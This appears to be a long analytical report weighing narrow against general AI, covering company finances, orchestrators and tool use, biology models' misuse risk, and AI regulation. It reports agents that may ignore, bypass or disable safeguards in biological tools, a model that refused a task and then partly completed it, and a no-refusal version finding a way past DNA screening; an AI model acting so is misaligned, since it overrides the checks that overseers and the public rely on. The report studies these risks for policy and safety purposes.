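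Meta had almost no other income to pay for it. Revenue rose by 26% over the year, but costs rose by 68%, and operating income fell by 37% to $13 billion. Legal settlements account for part of the fall. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital spending, which includes data centres, nearly doubled in a year. In July, Meta (2026) planned to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and in October it raised the lower figure to $135 billion. If profitable narrow services left companies with little reason to build general models, Meta could have kept improving its rankers and paid the rest of the money to its shareholders.

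Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, has more varied income. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts its revenue for the same quarter at $127.58 billion, including $63.35 billion from Search and related products. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI services to businesses, brought in $30.71 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
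|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| From Search (Alphabet) or advertising (Meta) | $63.4 billion | $63.1 billion |
| Operating income | $40.6 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Capital spending | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |

Alphabet's figures also illustrate the difference between existing income and the return on new investment. Search still brings in twice as much revenue as Cloud, but over a year its quarterly revenue grew by 12%, or about $6.8 billion, while Cloud's grew by 103%, or about $15.6 billion. Cloud's operating income rose by $7.5 billion, about four fifths of the increase for the whole company. A manager deciding where to invest the next billion dollars would give more weight to those increases than to the size of Search. But not all of Cloud's growth comes from general models, since customers can rent the same computers to train narrow models such as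 fraud scorers.

Even with Search, Alphabet's businesses did not generate enough cash to cover its capital spending. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that this spending was a record and left the company with a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that the spending equalled 121% of the cash from operations, which means that operations covered a little over four fifths of it. Alphabet had to get the rest elsewhere, and Rijo reports that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

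These figures don't show how much went to frontier models, because Alphabet and Meta also use their data centres for cloud customers, advertisement ranking and other work. Search is also no longer a purely narrow product. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited the company's AI investments with the fastest growth in search queries in five years.

Anthropic's growth suggests that a developer can fund frontier development without advertising, by selling general models and raising money from investors. But investors can lose confidence quickly, whereas advertising brings Meta about $60 billion every quarter. Profits from narrow models would probably matter most in a slump, when they would let Alphabet and Meta continue while other developers had to cut back.

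### The case for stopping at tools

Some people, prominently the physicist Max Tegmark, argue that society should forgo general agents even if companies would profit from them. As Sytsma summarises this position, controllable tools could bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risks of AGI. Karnofsky had earlier argued that a very capable tool might help researchers work out how to make agents safe. Some existing narrow models support the optimism about the benefits of such tools. WeatherNext, for example, improves hurricane warnings without having to plan or act.

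Sytsma calculates how large Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output through 2045. For a planner who is fairly relaxed about risk, they would have to be worth 23% of the total value of Tool World's output over the period (discounted at 8% a year), or 2.8 times the output of 2025. A very cautious planner would require only 10%, or 1.2 times the output of 2025, because they give most weight to the poor outcomes, in which agents add little.

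We can convert the first of these figures into a level of risk. That planner's satisfaction grows with the square root of output, so a chance *p* of losing everything multiplies the value of Agent World by (1 − *p*)². The planner is indifferent between the two worlds when:

1.23 × (1 − *p*)² = 1

*p* ≈ 0.10

So even this planner would choose tools if agents had more than about a 10% chance of destroying all output from the start. Under the same kind of formula, moderately or very cautious planners would accept no chance of total loss, which is probably too strict to be useful. The calculation also leaves out everything after 2045, when both the lost growth and the lives saved could be far greater.

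A comparison like this can justify a policy, but companies would not follow it voluntarily. If most developers gave up agents, the rest would have the whole market, and Gwern expects that some people would always choose to build them. Advocates of tools therefore need a rule that binds every developer, and probably every country with the computing power to train a frontier model. The success of narrow models would make such a rule less disruptive, since much of the economy could carry on as before. Under a ban on general agents, Stripe could keep scoring payments, but Anthropic might lose much of its business.

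## When general agents direct and build narrow models

A general agent can use narrow models as tools and train new ones, so companies don't have to choose between the two. An *orchestrator* is a general model that splits up a task and calls other models or tools to do the parts. If orchestrators become common, the number of narrow models may well rise. Supporters of the services picture and of the concentration view can both say they expected this.

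### How an orchestrator works

Suppose a factory manager asks an agent why so many appliances failed inspection last week. The agent acts as an orchestrator, splitting the question into parts such as fetching the photographs, classifying the defects and comparing them with the machines' settings. It sends the photographs to a vision model trained on defects and the settings to a statistics program, then checks the results. If the vision model could not classify a third of the photographs, the orchestrator might try another model before starting the next part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends orchestration for open-ended problems, where a developer can't list the parts in advance.

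*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) described an early system in which ChatGPT directed specialised models from the Hugging Face website. ChatGPT first split a request into tasks and identified which ones needed the results of others. For each task, the system found models of the right type, ranked them by downloads and gave ChatGPT descriptions of the most popular ones. ChatGPT chose one model for each task, the chosen models ran, and ChatGPT combined their results into an answer.

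In one example, a user supplied a picture of a person and asked for a new picture in the same pose, with a spoken description. ChatGPT planned six tasks, including pose detection, image generation and speech. It put pose detection before image generation, which needed the pose. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, human experts judged that the system succeeded on 63% of 130 test requests. The system had no stage for revising its plan after a poor result, whereas today's agents routinely revise theirs.

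In February 2026, Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a more capable orchestrator called Computer, which coordinates 19 models, according to Fortune (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 splits up the user's goal and writes code, Gemini does research, and other models make images and video, VentureBeat reports. When Computer runs into a problem, it creates more agents to solve it, according to Techzine. But Claude, Gemini and several of the others are general models, so Computer is a weaker example than HuggingGPT of an agent directing narrow models.

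*CyberNeuro* (2026) describes a closer match, a system for analysing brain scans and clinical data. A language model proposes which specialised program should handle a request, and that program does the scientific computation. Ordinary code with fixed rules checks the proposal before anything runs, including permissions and the risk of overwriting files. After the run, it checks that the expected result files exist and that other programs can read them.

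### A census of 177,000 tools

An agent's tools determine what it can do outside its own conversation. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish these tools in small packages called servers, which usually contain several tools each.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model then removed entries that were not real servers, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools. The model also sorted the tools into three types. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools change something, such as by editing a file or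 sending money. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

About half of the published tools can therefore only read. But action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

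The download figures are a rough guide to use. They cover only about a fifth of the servers. They also count installations, so they don't show whether an agent called a tool. Stein assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool in the package. A package with one reading tool and nine action tools would therefore count as 90% action, even if the agent used only the reading tool.

Most of these tools are ordinary software functions rather than machine-learning models, and two thirds are for software development and other computing work. The study is therefore better evidence about what agents can do than about how many narrow models they use. It also only partly supports the services picture. Agents use many specialised tools, but the fastest growth has been in tools that let one agent do almost anything a person could do at a computer.

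### Agents that train models

An agent can also build the narrow model it needs. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) was an early test of this. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model for a set task, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. The best agent OpenAI tested did well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions.

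More recently, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments, which matters because each training run uses expensive computing time. It set eight open-ended problems in AI development, including curating training data, fine-tuning existing models and modelling human preferences. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every test, ran the experiments on a single graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

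Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. They took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard and compared the computing time a person and a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier was 40 ÷ 20 = 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with about $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so the models have mainly become much quicker at reaching a good result.

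Progress on these problems was easier to measure than in most real research, since the model could always get a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two older Claude models fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also found no wholly new component in the 540 model submissions they examined, or in the experts' submissions.

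Cheaper development should lead to more narrow models. In the earlier card-payment example, a narrow fraud model cost $2 million to build and paid for itself only above about 1.9 billion payments. Suppose that an agent could build it for $200,000 while the other prices stayed the same. The two options would then cost the same after *n* payments, where:

200,000 + 0.00001*n* = 100,000 + 0.001*n*

*n* = 100,000 ÷ 0.00099 ≈ 101 million.

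For a shop with 100 million payments, the general model would previously have been far cheaper, but the general and narrow models would now cost about the same. In this case a more capable general agent makes narrow models *more* common. But the skills that Jaffe and Sherburn tested also help build general models, so the same agent could speed up frontier research.

### Drexler's map of tasks

Two late sections of *Reframing superintelligence* anticipated much of this. In section 38, Drexler argues that broad abilities, in people and in AI systems, are built on narrower ones. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers because each can learn their subject without learning the others. The manager who coordinates them needs to know only a little about each subject. Drexler expected AI systems to divide their work for the same reasons.

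One of his examples was a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training the experts came to specialise in different features of language. This is good evidence that specialisation is efficient, but weaker evidence that it is safe, because the developers trained all the experts together as one model and did not choose their roles.

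Section 39 explains how a system could find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, or vectors, so that similar ones are close together on a kind of map. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Let the first stand for how much a task involves images and the second for how much it involves language. A request to find cracks in a photograph of a weld might be (0.9, 0.1), a weld inspector (1, 0) and a translator (0, 1). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is near 1 when they point the same way:

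Weld inspector: 0.9 ÷ √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

Translator: 0.1 ÷ √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.11

The request therefore goes to the weld inspector. Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of the map, with larger tiles for broader services. If a task falls into a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service trains a new model to fill it. If that fails, an AI research system searches for new designs and training methods, delegating much of this work to narrower services.

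Today's orchestrators broadly resemble this. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) is particularly close, because its planner divides up a task without information about which workers are available, and a separate component matches the parts to workers. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) instead trained one language model to do both jobs. HuggingGPT also used one general model for both, and that model chose workers based on their descriptions in English.

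One result from TasteVal also counts slightly against dividing the work. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 both design the experiments and write the code, instead of passing its ideas to a separate coding agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the work was divided, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The single agent cost about half as much, partly because the divided version's cost included monitors. General models filled both roles in the divided version, so the comparison can't show how a team of narrow models would have done.

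### Where the planning happens

Supporters of the concentration view can accept that Drexler predicted the division of labour and still deny that it makes AI safer. They think the system's agency is in the orchestrator, and that narrow models only add to what it can do, like the services directed by Ngo's overseer. For example, an agent that can call a protein-design model can do things in biology that it could not do alone.

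The HuggingGPT experiments give this reply some support. Shen and colleagues tried three language models as the planner, each with the same website of specialised models to choose from. The system succeeded on 63% of requests with GPT-3.5, but on only 16% and 7% with two smaller open models, Vicuna and Alpaca. The specialised models were of little use to a planner that couldn't work out what to use them for. All three planners are very weak by current standards, though, and a planner's quality may matter less once it is good enough.

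Stein draws a similar distinction about risk. The language model underlying an agent determines how likely the agent is to misbehave, and its tools determine whether misbehaviour turns into harmful action. An agent that can only analyse data could still deceive its user, but it couldn't delete a database. On this account, the danger doesn't come from the orchestrator alone. Removing an untrustworthy agent's payment tools would reduce the risk without making the agent more trustworthy.

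This is also the best argument for the services reading. The fixed rules in CyberNeuro illustrate Hanson's point that people can control what passes between services more easily than what happens inside one. But this protection depends on the tools being narrow. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use and an obvious danger, as Stein notes, whereas an agent can use the same browser to download a necessary file or malware. As agents come to rely more on browsers and whole computers, it gets harder to write rules that allow the useful actions and block the rest.

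### Small models for routine work

Narrow models could also take over most of the work inside agents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that agents mostly use language models for a few repetitive jobs, such as extracting a date from an email or filling in a form for another program. A small model trained for one of these jobs would be good enough and much cheaper. The paper defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

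They describe how a company could make the switch. It would record the requests its agent sends to the large model, remove private information and group similar requests. It would then fine-tune a small model for each group, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. This is close to distillation, using examples from the agent's ordinary work.

For three open-source agents, the researchers estimated that small models could reliably handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls to large ones. They judged this from what each agent used its model for, rather than by replacing the calls and measuring what happened. They also concede that large models might stay cheap to run, because a central provider can keep its computers busy with many customers' requests.

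A calculation with invented prices shows why companies might switch anyway. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to a large model at 20 cents each, which costs $20. If small models take over 70 of the calls at 1 cent each, the cost falls to:

70 × $0.01 + 30 × $0.20 = $6.70

The company saves two thirds of the cost, and small models now make up most of the agent's activity. But the 30 remaining calls probably include the ones that matter most for safety. The researchers suggest that a large model could keep the "root agency", their term for deciding what to do next. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, including complex reasoning and safety-critical judgement. If the large model still makes the plan, most of the work could move to narrow models without changing who or what is in control.

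The NVIDIA researchers also describe a design in which ordinary code decides the order of the steps and every language model can be small and specialised. No model has to plan, so the design is much closer to what Drexler recommended. It suits work with a predictable sequence, such as processing invoices, better than work where each step depends on the result of the last one.

### General ability without a general member

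Both readings assume that we can say where the planning happens. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers a case in which we might not be able to. The paper argues that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. It cites Drexler's services model as a precedent but draws a more worrying conclusion from it.

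In their example, Agent A receives a request for a financial report and asks Agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures from the filings, Agent D runs the calculations, and Agent A writes the summary. The group can do a financial analysis that none of its members could do alone. With enough agents and a common way to communicate, such as MCP, a group might be able to do almost any mental task that people do.

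The change could be gradual, as agents acquire more skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator, since agents could find each other and buy each other's services in a market. Some of the narrow specialists could be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for small, specialised jobs.

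If they are right, developers could test every agent separately, find each one safe and still miss the danger. This is a problem for anyone who holds the concentration view and would monitor only the few most capable models. It is equally a problem for anyone reassured by the services picture, because a collection of limited services might start to behave like a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose running markets of agents in controlled environments, separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and monitoring what groups of agents can do together. In the earlier cases, by contrast, interacting programs caused harm without having any general ability as a group.

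The patchwork hypothesis looks less likely as individual models improve. It dates from a time when most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, and a single frontier agent could probably now produce the financial report. The patchwork also consists of agents that communicate and delegate, which fraud scorers don't do.

### What could separate the two readings

We can't work out which reading is right by counting narrow models, because a large and growing number is about equally likely on both. On the services reading, developers add narrow models because specialisation is efficient. On the concentration reading, a capable agent uses them because good tools are useful to any agent, and it can increasingly build its own. A count would not distinguish between two companies that each run 50 narrow models, even if one uses fixed code to call them in a set order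 and the other uses a general agent with access to the company's bank account.

A better test would give a weak and a strong planner the same difficult tasks, with and without specialised models, and compare the success rates. The following results are invented to show what each reading would predict.

| Planner | Without specialised models | With them, if ability depends mainly on the planner | With them, if ability depends mainly on the specialised models |
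|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 8% | 55% |
| Strong | 50% | 60% | 60% |

If the weak planner often succeeded once it had good specialised models, safety tests would have to cover the whole collection of models. If it still failed, testers could reasonably concentrate on the strongest planners. Shen and colleagues ran part of this experiment, varying the planner but not removing the specialised models. The answer may also differ between tasks, since designing a protein depends heavily on specialised models, whereas breaking into a computer network may depend mostly on planning.

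The dispute is about behavior as well as ability, because in the services picture, each part of a system keeps to its role. Researchers could test this by withdrawing a tool halfway through a task and telling the agent that it no longer has permission to do the step the tool performed. An agent that kept to its role would report the problem and stop. Another might look for a different way to do the step, or write or train a replacement for the tool. Agents already help write many tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new MCP servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If agents usually stopped, people could largely control them by controlling their tools, but taking away a narrow model would only delay agents that usually built a substitute.

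## Whether a single narrow model can pose catastrophic risk

Supporters of the services picture and of the concentration view usually treat individual narrow models as safe. This is clearly right for a fraud scorer or a weld inspector. The main exception is specialised biology models. They don't plan or act, and they often take far less computation to train than a frontier model, but some biosecurity experts worry that they could help someone cause a pandemic.

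### What biology models predict and design

Many biology models learn from proteins and DNA much as language models learn from text, since scientists write proteins and DNA as strings of letters. A trained model can predict things such as a molecule's shape or the effect of a mutation, or it can design a new molecule with a property the user wants. For example, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the protein model ESM3 designed a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. ESM3 can do several things with proteins, but it can't write a letter or browse the web, and a person decides what to do with its answers.

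Much of this knowledge can help people do harm as well as good. If a model predicts which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system, vaccine makers can prepare for them, but someone else could try to create them. Knowing which molecules are toxic helps drug designers avoid them, but it could also help someone choose a poison. Chan and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, though these were only predictions.

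Design models may also help disguise a known hazard. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of dangerous sequences, but a redesigned sequence might do the same harm without resembling any on the lists. Zakaria (2026) reports in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that Microsoft researchers found AI-designed sequences could get past the companies' screening tools, and that this finding led to updated tools.

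Drexler argued that optimising a system for a bounded task can make it safer, because developers leave out abilities the task doesn't need. That is a good argument about what a system might do by itself, but in some parts of biology the task itself is dangerous. A model that does such a task better is more useful to a malicious person, even if it can do little else.

### Thirteen tools marked red

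The broadest assessment of these models is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. Through literature searches and expert suggestions, its researchers found 1,131 AI biological tools according to Zakaria, or 1,107 according to Chan and colleagues. The researchers shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier of their field and assessed 57 closely, scoring both their misuse-relevant abilities and how mature and available they were.

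RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to misuse, and it doesn't mean that the tool could cause a pandemic.

Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 potentially dangerous tools (61.5%) were fully open source. They found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how easy it was to obtain, so developers were apparently not holding back the more dangerous ones. The researchers chose the 57 tools partly for their variety and misuse-relevant abilities, so the 23% that were potentially dangerous can't be used to estimate the share among all the tools.

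Developers can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous data out of its training. The developers of Evo 2, a large model of DNA, left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it further on such viruses, which gave it a modest version of the missing ability.

### From toxins to transmissible viruses

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assesses how much AI biological tools add to what a malicious person could already do. Its expert committee considered three uses of these tools.

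| Harmful use | What the tools could do in March 2025 | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and similar molecules | Design and redesign them | Probably local |
| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Model some specific features, with serious limitations | Epidemic or pandemic |
| Designing a virus from scratch | Nothing yet, and the committee knew of no suitable training data | Epidemic or pandemic |

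The tools therefore worked best for the least catastrophic use. A toxin doesn't spread from person to person, so it would be very hard for one to cause the several million deaths in Chin's definition of a catastrophe.

The last row is now partly out of date. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of them worked in the laboratory. The researchers based the designs on a known phage, and another study found that Evo 2's working phages stay close to known relatives. As of September 2026, nobody had published a laboratory-confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish. Such a pathogen would have to reproduce in people, spread between them and make them seriously ill, and a model that can write a working genome may not be able to give it any of these abilities.

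Experts disagree about how much existing tools increase risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites some who think current tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk and others who think AI will very probably help people develop chemical or biological weapons. It notes that few robust models of biological risk exist, so the disagreement may last for some time.

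The National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which governments decide in advance which developments would trigger a new assessment. For instance, if scientists collected good data linking viruses' sequences to how dangerous they are, governments would test whether models could now predict or design that property. The committee thought data would give the earliest warning, because a model can't learn a relationship that nobody has measured. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, December 2026) still found no mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances of this kind.

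### A lower computing threshold for biology

The US government once tried to identify risky biology models by how much computation developers used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10²³ (Peppin, 2025). ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, so it exceeded the biology threshold but not the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

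The lower threshold reflected the fact that a model's subject affects how dangerous it is at a given size. But many biological tools need only modest computing power and openly available data, as Zakaria points out, so even a threshold of 10²³ would miss them. Growth in computing power may also be a poor warning sign, because the working phages came after that growth had slowed. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, collected data on more than 360 biological models and found that their scale grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then much more slowly.

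### Expert users and laboratory work

A supporter of the concentration view can reply that a biology model is useless to most people. Users have to know which tool suits their problem, prepare the data, often write some code and judge whether the answer makes sense. Then someone has to physically produce the design and test it. The National Academies found that AI tools don't necessarily make this physical work easier. If so, the bigger change may come from general models that let less skilled people use the tools.

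The evidence for this reply is fairly good for laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modest intermediate progress. A 2026 study found that novices with language models were more than four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biosecurity-relevant tasks done entirely on a computer. Language models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and laboratories are becoming more automated, so the laboratory result may not hold for long. Chan and colleagues also describe an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

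In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested the first part of the reply directly. They asked agents based on seven language models to choose biological tools for particular jobs, and many scored around 80%. The agents did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of tool it needed. They could also operate two real tools, ESM3 and one that predicts immune escape, but most did not do so consistently. Many failures came from trouble handling data or working without supervision rather than from ignorance of biology, and better agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

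The expertise needed to use a narrow model is less of a safeguard against users who already have it. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some of these tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, whereas most concern about chatbots is that they might help novices. A government weapons programme that already has biologists and laboratories might gain little from a chatbot's explanations but a good deal from a better design model.

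### When a general model can rebuild the tool

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. OpenAI turned off its filters for biological risk during the assessment. In one test, described in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio gave the model scientific papers describing AI biological tools and asked it to reproduce the tools. According to the report, the model's versions achieved an average of 82% of the original tools' published performance.

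That 82% average could mean that five tools each reached 82%, in which case all five might be useful. It could also mean that four matched the original and one reached only 10%, which would leave anyone who needed the fifth without a usable substitute. Even so, the result weakens the case for controlling a dangerous narrow model by restricting access to it, because a general model may be able to build a substitute from a published description.

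Another test, ABLE, covers nine tasks in a protein-design project, from planning to checking the finished designs. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the highest-level planning but gave the best results SecureBio had seen on every task it attempted. In a separate test, a version trained without refusals reliably found a way past one commercial DNA-screening program, although SecureBio thought the approach would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for release refused that task. SecureBio's biologists found the model helpful even to experts but thought it still needed human judgement.

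Refusals therefore help keep narrow tools from people who would misuse them, but they are imperfect. After the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological requests in another SecureBio test, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. In April, SecureBio had found that GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task and then completed part of it anyway. Safeguards inside the biological tools may not help much either. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable these safeguards.

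The Forum argues that combining agents with biological tools could be dangerous in ways that tests of either alone would miss. A simple calculation with invented percentages shows why. Suppose that a malicious group must succeed at both design and production, that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the other, and that a biological tool helps only with design while a general model helps only with production.

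| What the group has | Design succeeds | Production succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Biological tool | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| General model | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Both | 50% | 10% | 5% |

The tool multiplies the danger by ten and the general model multiplies it by five, so together they multiply it by 50. The group in this example can operate the tool without help. For a group that can't, the tool adds nothing until a general model can run it, and then its full effect appears at once. Asking which of the two models is the dangerous one makes little sense, since removing either would prevent most of the increase.

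### A few hazardous models among a million

The earlier calculation gave each of a million narrow models a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. That figure is plausible for fraud scorers but not for every biology model. Suppose instead that 13 of the million each have a 0.1% chance of making a catastrophe possible, again an invented figure. If these chances are independent, the chance for the group is:

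1 − 0.999¹³ ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%.

The other 999,987 models still contribute a risk of about one in a million. The 13 would match the 4.9% risk from the five frontier systems if each had about a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their true chance may be much lower, and we can't add the two totals because some catastrophes would need both a biology model and a frontier model.

Supporters of the concentration view can still hold that a small number of systems carry most of the risk, but they can't find all of those systems by looking for breadth, agency or the largest training runs. Even if they called ESM3 a general model, as Bengio and colleagues do with AlphaFold 3, someone would still have to assess it.

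Drexler warned that AI services could help malicious people, so biology models don't refute him. But several of his safeguards, such as bounded tasks and human approval of important decisions, are meant to stop AI systems from acting against people's wishes. They offer little protection when the person giving approval wants to cause harm.

Slow diffusion offers only partial protection, because one person can download an open model long before most hospitals have adopted anything like it. But the physical steps are still slow, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society can intervene after a model exists. A US policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).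 The policy places these duties on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. A buyer without federal funding could still look for a supplier that doesn't check.

To assess the danger from the 13 red tools, someone has to examine what each one can design or predict, who can obtain it, and which general models can operate or rebuild it. A survey of banks, factories or advertising companies would reveal almost nothing about this danger.

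## How regulation divides narrow from general systems

The Global Risk Index examined 57 biological tools closely, but no government can do that for every AI system in use. Lawmakers have to decide in advance which systems need attention and who is responsible for them. If catastrophic risk comes mainly from a few general models, rules should bind the companies that develop them. If it comes from particular uses or from interactions between systems, rules should bind *deployers*, the banks, hospitals and other organisations that use AI, usually through the regulators of each industry. The European Union regulates both developers and deployers, while the main US laws on frontier AI bind developers.

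### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament research briefing, *AI Act*, 2025).

The first track covers uses. The Act bans a few, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and classes others as "high-risk". Annex III, the main list of high-risk uses, has eight categories, including hiring, education, policing, credit scoring and the control of electricity supplies. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, check its data and make human oversight possible. A bank's credit-scoring model is covered however small it is. Stripe's Radar is not, because fraud detection is exempt, and an advertisement ranker is covered only if it targets job advertisements. This makes sense for a track that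 mostly protects individuals' safety and rights, but the list would be a poor guide to which systems are most likely to cause a catastrophe.

The second track covers general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, and developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, passing this threshold is sufficient but not necessary. The European Commission can add a smaller model after considering seven criteria, such as its test results and number of users, and it can also change the threshold. A biology model such as ESM3, trained with about 10²⁴ operations, would be included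 only if the Commission accepted that it is a general-purpose model and then decided to add it.

The two tracks run on different timetables. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply the same day, but the EU postponed them by 16 months to December 2, 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duties haven't changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only delayed the rules and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Supporters of the delay cited simplification and competitiveness, so the delay doesn't show that lawmakers now think narrow systems are safe.

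A narrow product can fall under both tracks. A company that turns someone else's general-purpose system into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on a provider's duties, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The developer of the underlying model still has its own duties. This division of duties suits narrow systems built on a general model, such as the complaints desk.

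### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both regulate developers, and they now use nearly the same definitions. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed identified large developers by their spending on computation and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to rewrite much of it to follow California's approach.

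| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), with the agreed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of such models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework, supervised by a new state office |
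| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, $3 million for later violations |

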